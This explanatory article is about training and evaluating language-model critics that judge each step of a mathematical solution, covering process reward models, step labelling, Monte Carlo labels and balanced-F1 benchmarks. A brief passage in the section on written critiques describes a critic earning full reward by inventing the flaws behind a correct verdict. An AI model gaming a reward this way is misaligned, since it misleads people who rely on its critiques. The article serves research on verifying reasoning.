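# Step-by-step critique of language model reasoning: writing, re-examining and merging critiques

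## What it means to critique a solution step by step

Step-by-step critique is a method for finding mistakes in a language model's written reasoning. Given a hard question, the model usually writes out its working before it answers. Researchers treat this working as a reasoning chain, a sequence of steps in which each line or short paragraph advances the argument. For each step, a critic, which is also a language model, writes a critique that briefly examines whether the step holds and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

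A small problem in probability is enough to show most of what can go wrong. What is the probability that an integer drawn at random from 1 to 60 is divisible by 3 or 5? A model answers in four steps:

- Step 1: There are 20 multiples of 3.
- Step 2: There are 12 multiples of 5.
- Step 3: So 32 integers qualify.
- Step 4: The probability is 32/60 = 8/15.

Steps 1 and 2 are right. Step 3 is wrong because 15, 30, 45 and 60 are multiples of both 3 and 5, so the addition counts each of them twice. The correct count is 28, which makes the probability 28/60 = 7/15. Step 4 divides and simplifies correctly, but it uses the wrong count from step 3.

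An answer key shows that 8/15 is wrong, but not where the mistake is. It wouldn't reveal any mistake if a second error cancelled the first. Suppose step 2 had miscounted the multiples of 5 as 8. Step 3 would then give 20 + 8 = 28, and the final answer would be 7/15, which matches the key. The solution would pass despite the false count in step 2 and the same faulty addition in step 3.

### Right answers from wrong steps

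Lucky answers of this kind are common enough to sort into types. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators review solutions with correct answers from a small model trained with rewards for final answers only. They found six patterns. In one, bad algebra gives the right number by coincidence, as when the model cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. Some solutions divided by x without checking that x was not zero, or tested a rule on three cases and concluded that it always held.

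In a miracle step, the pattern that gives the paper its title, the correct value appears after some muddled working that doesn't lead to it. To find out where such values come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with the other patterns. The researchers take this as a sign that the model partly remembers answers from its training data. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

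*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known figures on how often solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in its 3,400 solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% on the harder MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections that reach Olympiad level. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so these rates are dated, but the increase with difficulty is probably more durable. It is much safer to infer a wrong step from a wrong answer than sound steps from a right one, since solutions with a wrong answer in which the experts could find no wrong step made up less than 1%.

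Stronger models give fewer right answers with unsound reasoning, but they vary widely. Mang and colleagues put 32 questions to several leading models of 2025 and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. They had picked the questions because their small model's right answers to them were all unsound, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in everyday use. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) provides a broader measure, with human judgments of more than 5,000 model-written proofs. When the proof had to be correct as well as the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Ranking models by final answers could therefore give a rather different order from ranking them by sound proofs.

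The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one step unfaithful to the source still reached the correct answer. In some, the model relied on remembered facts that happened to agree with the document. In others, it corrected the error in a later step, which is less serious because the final argument may then be sound.

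Final answers also can't be used to check the work that most needs checking. A proof doesn't end in a number that can be compared with an answer key, and open problems have no key at all. Both problems motivate *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which adds that models trained on final-answer rewards still often write invalid proofs and accept invalid proofs as valid.

### Scores and written reasons

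The older way to check steps automatically gives numbers instead of text. A reward model is a model that grades outputs, usually so that the grades can guide training or pick the best of several attempts. An outcome reward model grades the whole solution once. A process reward model (PRM) grades every step. In the standard form, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) defines it, the PRM takes the problem x and the solution up to step t and returns

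rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where f is the trained network and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, read each score as the probability that the step is correct and multiply the scores to grade the solution. If a PRM gave the four steps above 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.06.

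The 0.10 is useful because it marks step 3 as the likely error, and producing it takes little compute, since a PRM can score all four steps in a single pass over the text. But the score comes without an explanation. A person who doubts it has to redo the work, and a model told to revise step 3 must guess whether the fault lies in the arithmetic, the counting or the reading of the question. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the common complaints against score-only models. A written critique of the same step could read, "Adding 20 and 12 counts 15, 30, 45 and 60 twice; subtract 4." This critique includes the correction, and anyone can check it in seconds.

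PRMs and critics overlap. A generative PRM gives its judgments as text, and *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and another that writes a rationale before each verdict. The second is effectively a critic. Because it writes its reasons first, it can work through the step before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that the best general models, prompted as critics, outperformed the open-source PRMs they tested, and they credit this extra reasoning for the difference.

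*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the value of step-level critique. A supervisor model criticised a second model's solution and the second model revised it, for up to four rounds. In one condition the supervisor critiqued individual steps; in the other, the same supervisor judged only the final answer. The second model scored 94.9% with step-level critique and 86.4% with final-answer judgements on graduate-level science questions, 90.0% and 80.0% on competition mathematics, and 50.0% and 37.9% on programming.

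Those gaps should be treated with caution because each figure comes from a single run, the mathematics test has only 30 problems, and Chen reports the step-level method at its best number of rounds. On the mathematics test, sampling five answers and taking the most common one did almost as well, at 88.9%. Critique can also make results worse. One solver scored 90.2% alone but never above 80.0% when it revised its work using a supervisor's comments. Still, step-level comments did better than answer-level comments on all three tests, as one would expect if telling a solver where it went wrong helps it keep the parts that were right.

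A written critique, unlike a score, can be false in its details. Shao and colleagues point out that a model trained only to match expert scores can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. For example, a critic that rejected step 3 above by claiming there are 19 multiples of 3 would reach the right verdict for a false reason.

### The critic's task

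Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, give the task a form that most of the later discussion can use. The input is a problem P and a solution divided into steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The output is the sequence

(c₁, j₁, c₂, j₂, …, cₖ, jₖ, a),

where cᵢ is the critique of step sᵢ, jᵢ is the verdict on that step, and a is the first-error index, the number of the earliest incorrect step. The critic works forward from the first step and stops as soon as it judges a step incorrect, in which case a = k. If it gets to the end without finding an error, then k = n and a = −1. It has no answer key. It does have the whole solution in view, later steps included, whereas the PRM formula above uses only the steps so far.

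For the running example, the right output stops at k = 3, so step 4 gets no verdict. The verdicts are "correct", "correct" and "incorrect", and the first-error index is 3.

Stopping at the first mistake avoids having to decide whether a step like step 4 is wrong when its arithmetic is correct but its conclusion is false. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value; people can reasonably disagree about how to mark the steps that follow. Lightman and colleagues, who also used human judgments only up to the first mistake, add a practical reason. Without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake, so locating it takes the human labeller little extra work. The drawback is that a second, independent error stays hidden. If step 4 had also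 simplified 32/60 incorrectly, the output would be the same, and someone who repaired step 3 would need another round of critique to find the second error.

The boundaries between steps are less clear than the notation suggests. Many models separate paragraphs with blank lines, so software can split a solution there. But Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had a break after every fragment while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so they had a language model redo the breaks before the experts began. Longer steps make it easier to identify which step contains an error, but harder to locate the error within that step.

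Yang and colleagues use −1 both as a verdict, meaning that a step is incorrect, and as a first-error index, meaning that no step is incorrect. The two uses sometimes appear a line apart. In ProcessBench, −1 is only the index for a solution without errors, while in PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, it is the label for a bad step. Yang and colleagues also count steps from 1, while ProcessBench counts from 0, so the double counting in the example has index 3 under the first scheme and 2 under the second. From here on, verdicts are written as "correct" or "incorrect", −1 is only a first-error index meaning that there is no error, and steps are numbered from 1.

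A critic can write each cᵢ in one attempt or re-examine its own work. To produce training examples, Yang and colleagues have a model first write a critique of one step. For step 3, this critique might only repeat the sum, 20 + 12 = 32, and accept it. A second critique then either tests the step by a different method or checks the first critique for mistakes. In this example, it might list the numbers that qualify, show that 15 is in both lists, and judge the step incorrect. Finally, the model merges the two critiques into one with a single verdict, written as though one reader had checked the step, had doubts and looked again.

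### From critics of summaries to critics of steps

The idea of training a model to write criticism began outside mathematics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries of short texts, including summaries the models had written themselves. People looking for flaws found about 50% more with the help of these critiques. The researchers trained the models on separate tasks, which included deciding whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, deciding whether a description is valid, and using the description to rewrite the answer. They found no clear trend of the ability to describe flaws catching up with the ability to detect them as models grew. A model may therefore detect a flaw but fail to describe it, so its written critique may not reflect everything it can detect.

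*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained largely on code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. It takes a question and an answer and attaches comments to quoted passages of the answer. On naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred critiques written by models to those written by people in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Because this kind of critic comments only where it sees a problem, a passage without comments may be one it judged correct or one it overlooked. A step-level critic must judge every step until it finds an error.

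Judging every step began in work on scoring solutions. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process feedback on grade-school mathematics and found similar final performance. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder problems, with a stronger model and 800,000 human step labels, and process feedback did clearly better. Their process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of the test problems. ProcessBench then tested both PRMs and prompted critics on finding the first error in a solution, and *DeepCritic* trained a critic specifically for that task.

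Later work uses harder material and defines a step more loosely. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests step-level checking on the strongest models' answers to recent, open-ended Olympiad problems. The verifier of Shao and colleagues lists the issues in a whole proof and then gives one score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and another model checks whether the issues are real. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), the checker first rewrites the solution as an ordered list of claims, so the steps no longer depend on where the solver started a new paragraph. It then tests each claim in turn, using tools such as an equation solver when it needs them. For the running example, such a list could state a claim that the original four lines left out, that no number is a multiple of both 3 and 5.

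## Deciding what counts as an error and where labels come from

Researchers check a critic's verdict on a step by comparing it with a label, the reference judgment of that step. Two careful groups can label the same solution differently because they divide it into different steps, disagree about when a weak step becomes a wrong one, or get their labels from different sources.

### Where one step ends

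Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping long reasoning chains early, lists four ways researchers divide reasoning into steps: splitting at every sentence or even every word fragment, splitting at blank lines, making the solver write a special marker between steps, and asking a language model to divide the text. Splitting at blank lines is the most common.

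Blank lines also appear inside code and long derivations, so *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits text only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. It avoids using a language model because such models split the same long text differently from one run to the next and sometimes change the wording. Zheng and colleagues, who did use one, found altered content in under 0.5% of solutions and dropped those whose final answer had changed. Even a rare change can spoil a label. For example, if a model corrected "32 integers" to "28 integers", it would remove the error that the critic should find. To prevent such changes, *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning towards the best explanation, requires the model that splits the text to copy each piece exactly and keep any existing numbering. Without numbering, a new step begins where the solver "stops doing one thing and starts doing the next".

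Shorter steps are less likely to mix different kinds of thinking, but there are more of them to label. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared splitting by paragraph with splitting by sentence on a sample of 100 reasoning chains. Splitting by sentence raised the share of steps that contained a single kind of thinking from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the average number of steps per chain from 111.7 to 182.3.

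More steps also give a critic more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. It would pass a correct five-step solution about 90% of the time, but a 20-step one only about 67% of the time. Smaller steps are probably easier to judge, which would offset some of this effect. Numerical scores have a milder form of the problem. Lightman and colleagues note that multiplying step scores creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

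Very long steps are a problem too, and *Hard2Verify* left out answers made up of a few long, dense steps. How an answer is split into steps can also change the label. If the solver in the running example had written steps 1 to 3 as one paragraph, the first-error index would be 1 instead of 3 for the same mistake.

### What makes a step incorrect

Zheng and colleagues gave their expert annotators four kinds of error to look for:

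- Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, algebra or uses of a formula, such as counting 8 multiples of 5 between 1 and 60.
- Logical errors are invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions, such as inferring that no number is a multiple of both 3 and 5 because both are prime.
- Conceptual errors come from misunderstanding the problem or an idea in it, such as reading "3 or 5" as "3 and 5".
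- Completeness errors are missing conditions or justifications that the solution needs, such as forgetting that a length can't be negative.

Step 3 of the running example fits at least two of these. It assumes without justification that the two lists have no number in common, and it misapplies the rule for adding counts. Zheng and colleagues considered it impractical to sort errors by type, so the experts marked only where the first error occurred. The experts could also use their own judgment about errors that didn't fit any of the listed types.

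*Hard2Verify* uses a stricter standard, taken from mathematics competitions. A step must be true, and the solver must have supported it. "X follows from Y" fails if the solver hasn't justified Y or has applied it improperly. ProcessBench's completeness category also covers missing justifications, but only where the gap affects the validity of the solution. A true lemma stated without proof could pass under ProcessBench's standard but fail under Hard2Verify's. Human graders using the Hard2Verify standard passed 1,080 of 1,860 steps, or 58%.

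PRM800K has a third label, neutral, for steps that are true but useless. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and free of computations that are hard to verify. A positive step had to meet the same conditions and also make progress towards the solution. In the running example, a line saying "We want the integers that are multiples of 3 or of 5" would be neutral. All other steps were negative, so even a correct step could be labelled negative if it contained a calculation too hard to check easily.

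A critic with only two verdicts has to count neutral steps as either positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues tried both when they used their PRM to pick the best of many solutions, and the choice made little difference. When they scored each solution by the product of its step scores, counting neutral as positive gave a 78.2% success rate and counting it as negative gave 77.4%. When they used the lowest step score instead, the rates were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively.

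Yang and colleagues recode PRM800K's neutral label as correct. In the prompt for their first critiques, they likewise instruct the model to pass irrelevant transitions as long as no critical information is missing. "Correct" therefore means only that a step contains no error, so a solution could go in circles without any step being marked wrong. Lightman and colleagues had a similar problem early in their data collection, when labelling continued from whichever acceptable step came next. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but barely advanced the solution.

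### Steps that come after an error

Step 4 of the running example divides 32 by 60 correctly, but 32 is the wrong count. Researchers treat such a step in three main ways, each with a different result.

The simplest policy is to stop at the first error, as ProcessBench and DeepCritic do, so step 4 gets no verdict. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does the same and discards every later step from its dataset.

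Another approach judges each step as if its premises were correct, so step 4 passes. This keeps the critic focused on new mistakes, but labeling the step only "correct" would hide that 8/15 is wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) puts inherited mistakes in their own category, "accumulation error", separate from calculation and logic errors.

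*Hard2Verify* applies the strictest rule, rejecting any step derived from an earlier mistake. This rules out "error carried forward", the examiners' practice of giving credit for sound work based on a wrong figure. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, is slightly more lenient. A step that only restates the current position can pass, but a step that uses the false claim to reach a conclusion fails and is given the error type of the original mistake. Step 4 fails under both rules.

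The treatments also differ when a later step corrects an earlier mistake. Suppose the solution had a fifth step: "I counted 15, 30, 45 and 60 twice, so 28 integers qualify and the answer is 7/15."

| Treatment | Step 3 (the false count) | Step 4 (the division) | Step 5 (the repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Incorrect | No verdict | No verdict |
| Judge each step given its premises | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
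| Fail what depends on the error | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

Step 5 passes in the last row because it replaces the false count instead of building on it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) makes this a rule for models that often revisit their work: after an error, a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. *Hard2Verify*, however, marks the whole response incorrect if any step is incorrect, even if a later step repairs it, which is reasonable for a finished proof but harsh for rough working.

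Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, take a different route and track whether the solution currently contains an unrepaired error. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: αₜ, that the step breaks a sound argument, and βₜ, that it repairs a faulty one. If pₜ is the probability that the argument is sound after step t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ.

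As an invented example, suppose the probability is 0.10 before step 5, and the step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.90. The probability after the step is then 0.095 + 0.81, or about 0.9. Gan and colleagues found that setting β to zero, so that no argument could recover, made the model worse on all four kinds of test they ran. Training data for such a model are scarce because PRM800K and similar datasets mostly stop at the first error.

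### Labels from people

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000 after removing quality-control items and steps that labellers couldn't complete. They admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test, and they kept mixing in test questions afterwards. Labellers saw the final answer to each problem but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

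Annotators need more help and more time to label harder problems. Zheng and colleagues gave annotators worked solutions, because even those with doctoral-level training hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Three experts labelled each model-generated solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three experts never agreed. Among the erroneous solutions they kept from their hardest source, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%. Discarding the disputed solutions made the remaining labels more reliable, but the set probably contains fewer of the disputable cases that a critic would meet in practice. Labelling the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes per step, including reviews.

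The choice of solutions also affects the mix of labels. Lightman and colleagues mainly showed people wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, to get more information from each label. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this main phase reached the correct answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution usually has several correct steps before its first mistake. A critic that passed every step would find no errors but still agree with nearly three quarters of these labels.

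### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to build step labels without human annotators, which Yang and colleagues follow when human labels are unavailable. It needs only problems with known answers. Software cuts the solution after step t and gives the problem and the steps so far to a language model, which finishes the solution N separate times. The estimate for the step is

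ĉₜ = (number of continuations that reach the known answer) / N.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning it comes from random sampling. The fraction of continuations that succeed can be used directly as a soft label, or converted to a hard label that marks the step correct or incorrect. Most often, a step is marked correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With N = 8 continuations per step, labeling the four steps of the running example takes 32 continuations and no human time.

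Yang and colleagues use a more demanding rule. For a solution with a wrong answer, step k is the first error if every continuation from step k or any later step fails, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed. If no step meets both conditions, they discard the solution. They give a solution with a correct answer the index −1, meaning no error, only if more than half of the continuations from each intermediate step succeed. They also discard problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, as too easy or too hard.

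The invented counts below show how the rules work on the running example. Each row gives a different continuing model's successes out of 8. The true first error is step 3 in every row.

| Continuing model | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Index under the stricter rule | Index if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
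| C | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | Discard | 4 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Discard | 3 |

Model A uses the false count and never corrects it, which gives the right label. Model B corrects the double counting in five of its eight attempts, so step 3 appears correct and step 4 is labeled as the error. The stricter rule discards some data by removing the doubtful cases C and D, but it keeps B's wrong label.

The count measures whether a particular model can still reach the answer, which depends on the model's skill at repairing mistakes as well as on the step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. Monte Carlo labels are training data for a value model. *SCAN* (2025) likewise concludes that a PRM trained on them learns only how likely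 the continuing model is to finish correctly. A sound step can also be mislabelled as an error if the model can't complete the work that follows.

Labels can even reward a second mistake. In the lucky variant of the running example, step 2 miscounted the multiples of 5 as 8, and step 3 added 20 and 8 to get 28, the correct total. A continuation from step 2 would get 24 and fail if it correctly subtracted the four shared numbers, but would succeed if it forgot to subtract them. Nearly every continuation from step 3 would reach 7/15, so the faulty addition would look correct.

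Taking more samples doesn't solve this, and it makes the one-success rule more lenient. If each continuation succeeds with probability r, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the chance of a "correct" label as

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

If the model repairs a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation reaches the right answer is 57% with 8 continuations and 97% with 32. The paper also finds that "correct" labels based on few successes are the least reliable, which supports Yang and colleagues' requirement that more than half of the continuations succeed.

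### How well automatic labels hold up

The most direct test of Monte Carlo labels is to compare them with human ones. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, did this on part of PRM800K with seven continuing models and the one-success rule. The labels matched human judgments on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion, so a bigger continuing model does not necessarily produce better labels. Xie and colleagues then used another model to find continuations that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step, and counted those as failures, which raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. This keeps some wrong steps from being labelled correct, but it can't fix the label of a correct step whose continuations all failed for other reasons.

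*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports much better agreement. It labels most steps by comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it, so a sharp drop can count against a step even if some continuations still succeed. Human reviewers changed 46 of 450 labels (10.2%). But they were correcting existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The task was also writing software tests, so the figure is weak evidence about agreement in mathematics.

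PRMs trained on poorer labels are worse at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three kinds of label and tested how well they found the first error in ProcessBench solutions. They measured balanced F1, which is high only if a model both accepts correct solutions and locates errors. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, and one trained on the same solutions with a language model's judgments of each step scored 46.5. Human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third as many examples, but they covered different solutions, so the first two scores are more directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model agreed about the error's location. About 40% remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels. Several critics can also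 produce labels by voting.

The worst result comes from training a PRM partly on its own predictions, which require no extra human labeling. Gan and colleagues trained such a PRM as a baseline, using some human labels and the model's own confident predictions. In solutions without human step labels, they labeled a step "correct" if the PRM scored it at 0.9 or above and "incorrect" if it scored it at 0.1 or below. This PRM scored 2.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.6 for one trained on the human labels alone. A score that low means that it almost never passed correct solutions or almost never located errors. However, its scores still distinguished better from worse to some extent, since it guided a search for solutions to MATH problems four to six percentage points better than the model trained on human labels alone.

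These pseudo-labels involve no sampled continuations, so the collapse isn't evidence against the Monte Carlo method. It also doesn't rule out every use of a model's own predictions. Xie and colleagues started with a full set of filtered Monte Carlo labels and used their PRM's predictions to replace only the labels that strongly conflicted with them. Over several rounds of training, the PRM's ProcessBench score rose from 44.3 to 57.4. Gan and colleagues' baseline used its own predictions from the start of training, before it had learned much from the human labels, which may be why it collapsed.

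## Scoring a critic against human labels

The simplest way to score a critic is to count how often its verdicts match the human labels. That count is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as in the main phase of PRM800K, where most of the labelled steps are correct. Most papers therefore score sound and flawed solutions separately and combine the results.

### Two rates and one score

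The acceptance rate is the share of sound solutions that the critic passes. The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that it judges correctly. If the task is to find the first error, the critic must give the exact step, so one that blames step 4 when the labeled error is in step 3 gets no more credit than one that passes the solution. Papers usually call these two rates the true positive rate and the true negative rate, where "positive" means a sound solution.

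Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates. If A is the acceptance rate and D the detection rate, then

F = 2AD / (A + D).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions, and a critic passes 90 of the sound ones (A = 90) and correctly locates the error in 40 of the flawed ones (D = 40). Its balanced F1 is 2 × 90 × 40 / 130 = 55.4. A critic that passes everything scores 0 because D = 0, and one that rejects everything scores 0 because A = 0. A plain average would give the former 50 and the latter up to 50, not far below the first critic's 65.

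The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two rates, so improving that rate raises the score most. Finding one more flawed solution would raise the first critic's score by about 1 point, while passing one more sound solution would raise it by only 0.2.

Balanced F1 is easy to confuse with ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If sound solutions are the positives, recall is the acceptance rate, and precision is the share of solutions the critic passes that are sound. Balanced F1 uses the detection rate instead of precision. *ProcessBench* calls this quantity "F1", and *Hard2Verify* introduces the longer name to avoid the confusion.

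The difference matters because precision depends on the mix of solutions. If the critic above passes all 60 of the flawed solutions it gets wrong, its ordinary F1 is 72.0, against 66.7 for a critic that passes everything. If there are instead 900 sound solutions and 100 flawed ones, and the first critic's two rates stay the same, the critic that passes everything has the higher ordinary F1, 94.7 against 91.5. The balanced scores are still 55.4 for the first critic and 0 for the one that passes everything.

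Balanced F1 doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed solutions, so it doesn't show how often an alarm is justified. Among those 1,000 solutions, the working critic would raise 40 true alarms and 90 false ones. The score also doesn't show whether a critic tends to miss errors or reject sound solutions. A critic that found 90% of the errors but passed only 40% of the sound solutions would get the same 55.4.

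For example, Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on the MR-GSM8K benchmark. It accepted 86.0% of the sound solutions and correctly identified the first error in 33.4% of the flawed ones. The formula gives 2 × 86.0 × 33.4 / 119.4 = 48.1, which is the score they report.

### The labelled solutions

ProcessBench is the usual test of whether a critic can find the first error in a solution. Twelve open models wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the Olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each source. Many of the correctly answered solutions to the harder problems contained wrong steps, so flawed solutions outnumber sound ones three to one in the Omni-MATH part. The headline score is the unweighted average of balanced F1 over the four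 parts, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from each of the others.

MR-GSM8K also has human labels on model-written solutions to grade-school math problems. Yang and colleagues use the 1,418 solutions whose questions come from the original GSM8K dataset. These solutions are split almost evenly between sound and flawed.

Their third test, the second-phase test set of PRM800K, is much less balanced, with 2,078 flawed solutions and 586 sound ones. Zheng and colleagues don't consider it a proper test of finding errors because, they say, its flawed solutions stop at the first wrong step. If a critic sees the solutions in this form, it could tell from a missing ending that the last step shown is wrong. Critics don't seem to use this clue, though. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right step in only 31.5% of the flawed solutions.

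*Hard2Verify* is the hardest of these benchmarks. It has 200 responses by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a critic can't get by on remembering the answer. Each response went through one round of labelling and three of review. The 52 annotators labelled all 1,860 steps instead of stopping at the first mistake, which allows three tasks:

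- judging every step;
- judging the whole response, which counts as sound only if every step is correct;
- naming the first incorrect step, as in ProcessBench.

The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 responses are sound. Each sound response therefore changes the acceptance rate by 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between critics on the last two tasks mean little.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has results for finding the first error on all of these sets. The first six rows below come from Yang and colleagues, and the last comes from the Hard2Verify paper, which used its own prompt.

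| Benchmark | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K (subset) | 693 | 725 | 92.6% | 59.7% | 72.6 |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 193 | 207 | 96.9% | 57.5% | 72.2 |
| ProcessBench, MATH | 406 | 594 | 94.8% | 36.2% | 52.4 |
| PRM800K test set | 586 | 2,078 | 84.3% | 31.0% | 45.3 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 241 | 759 | 92.5% | 28.1% | 43.1 |
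| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 339 | 661 | 94.4% | 26.9% | 41.9 |
| Hard2Verify | 42 | 158 | 42.9% | 10.1% | 16.4 |

### How scores fall with difficulty

This critic accepts correct solutions at nearly the same rate across the four parts of ProcessBench, but it misses more errors as the problems get harder. Its detection rate on the Olympiad-level problems is about half its rate on the grade-school ones.

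In Zheng and colleagues' main results, all but one of the models scored lower on the Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench than on GSM8K, and the exception was a weak critic throughout. The drops varied widely. Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM, fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, fell only from 93.2 to 82.4. Because o1-mini already averaged 87.9, ProcessBench left little room to tell strong critics apart, even when it was new.

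The drop from ProcessBench to *Hard2Verify* is larger. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best PRMs on the older benchmark, falls from 78.3 to 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, falls from 58.0 to 2.5. The larger share of flawed responses can't explain this, because balanced F1 doesn't depend on that share. But the problems are also harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the annotators rejected steps that were true but lacked support. Any of these could contribute to the drop.

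How well a critic finds errors seems to depend on which model wrote the solution. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged one another's responses and their own, all three found errors most easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest detection rates on responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A critic's score on solutions by older models may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it would check solutions by newer ones.

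The figures for individual critics on Hard2Verify's three tasks show where the weaker ones fail:

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps detected | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, whole response | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
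| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

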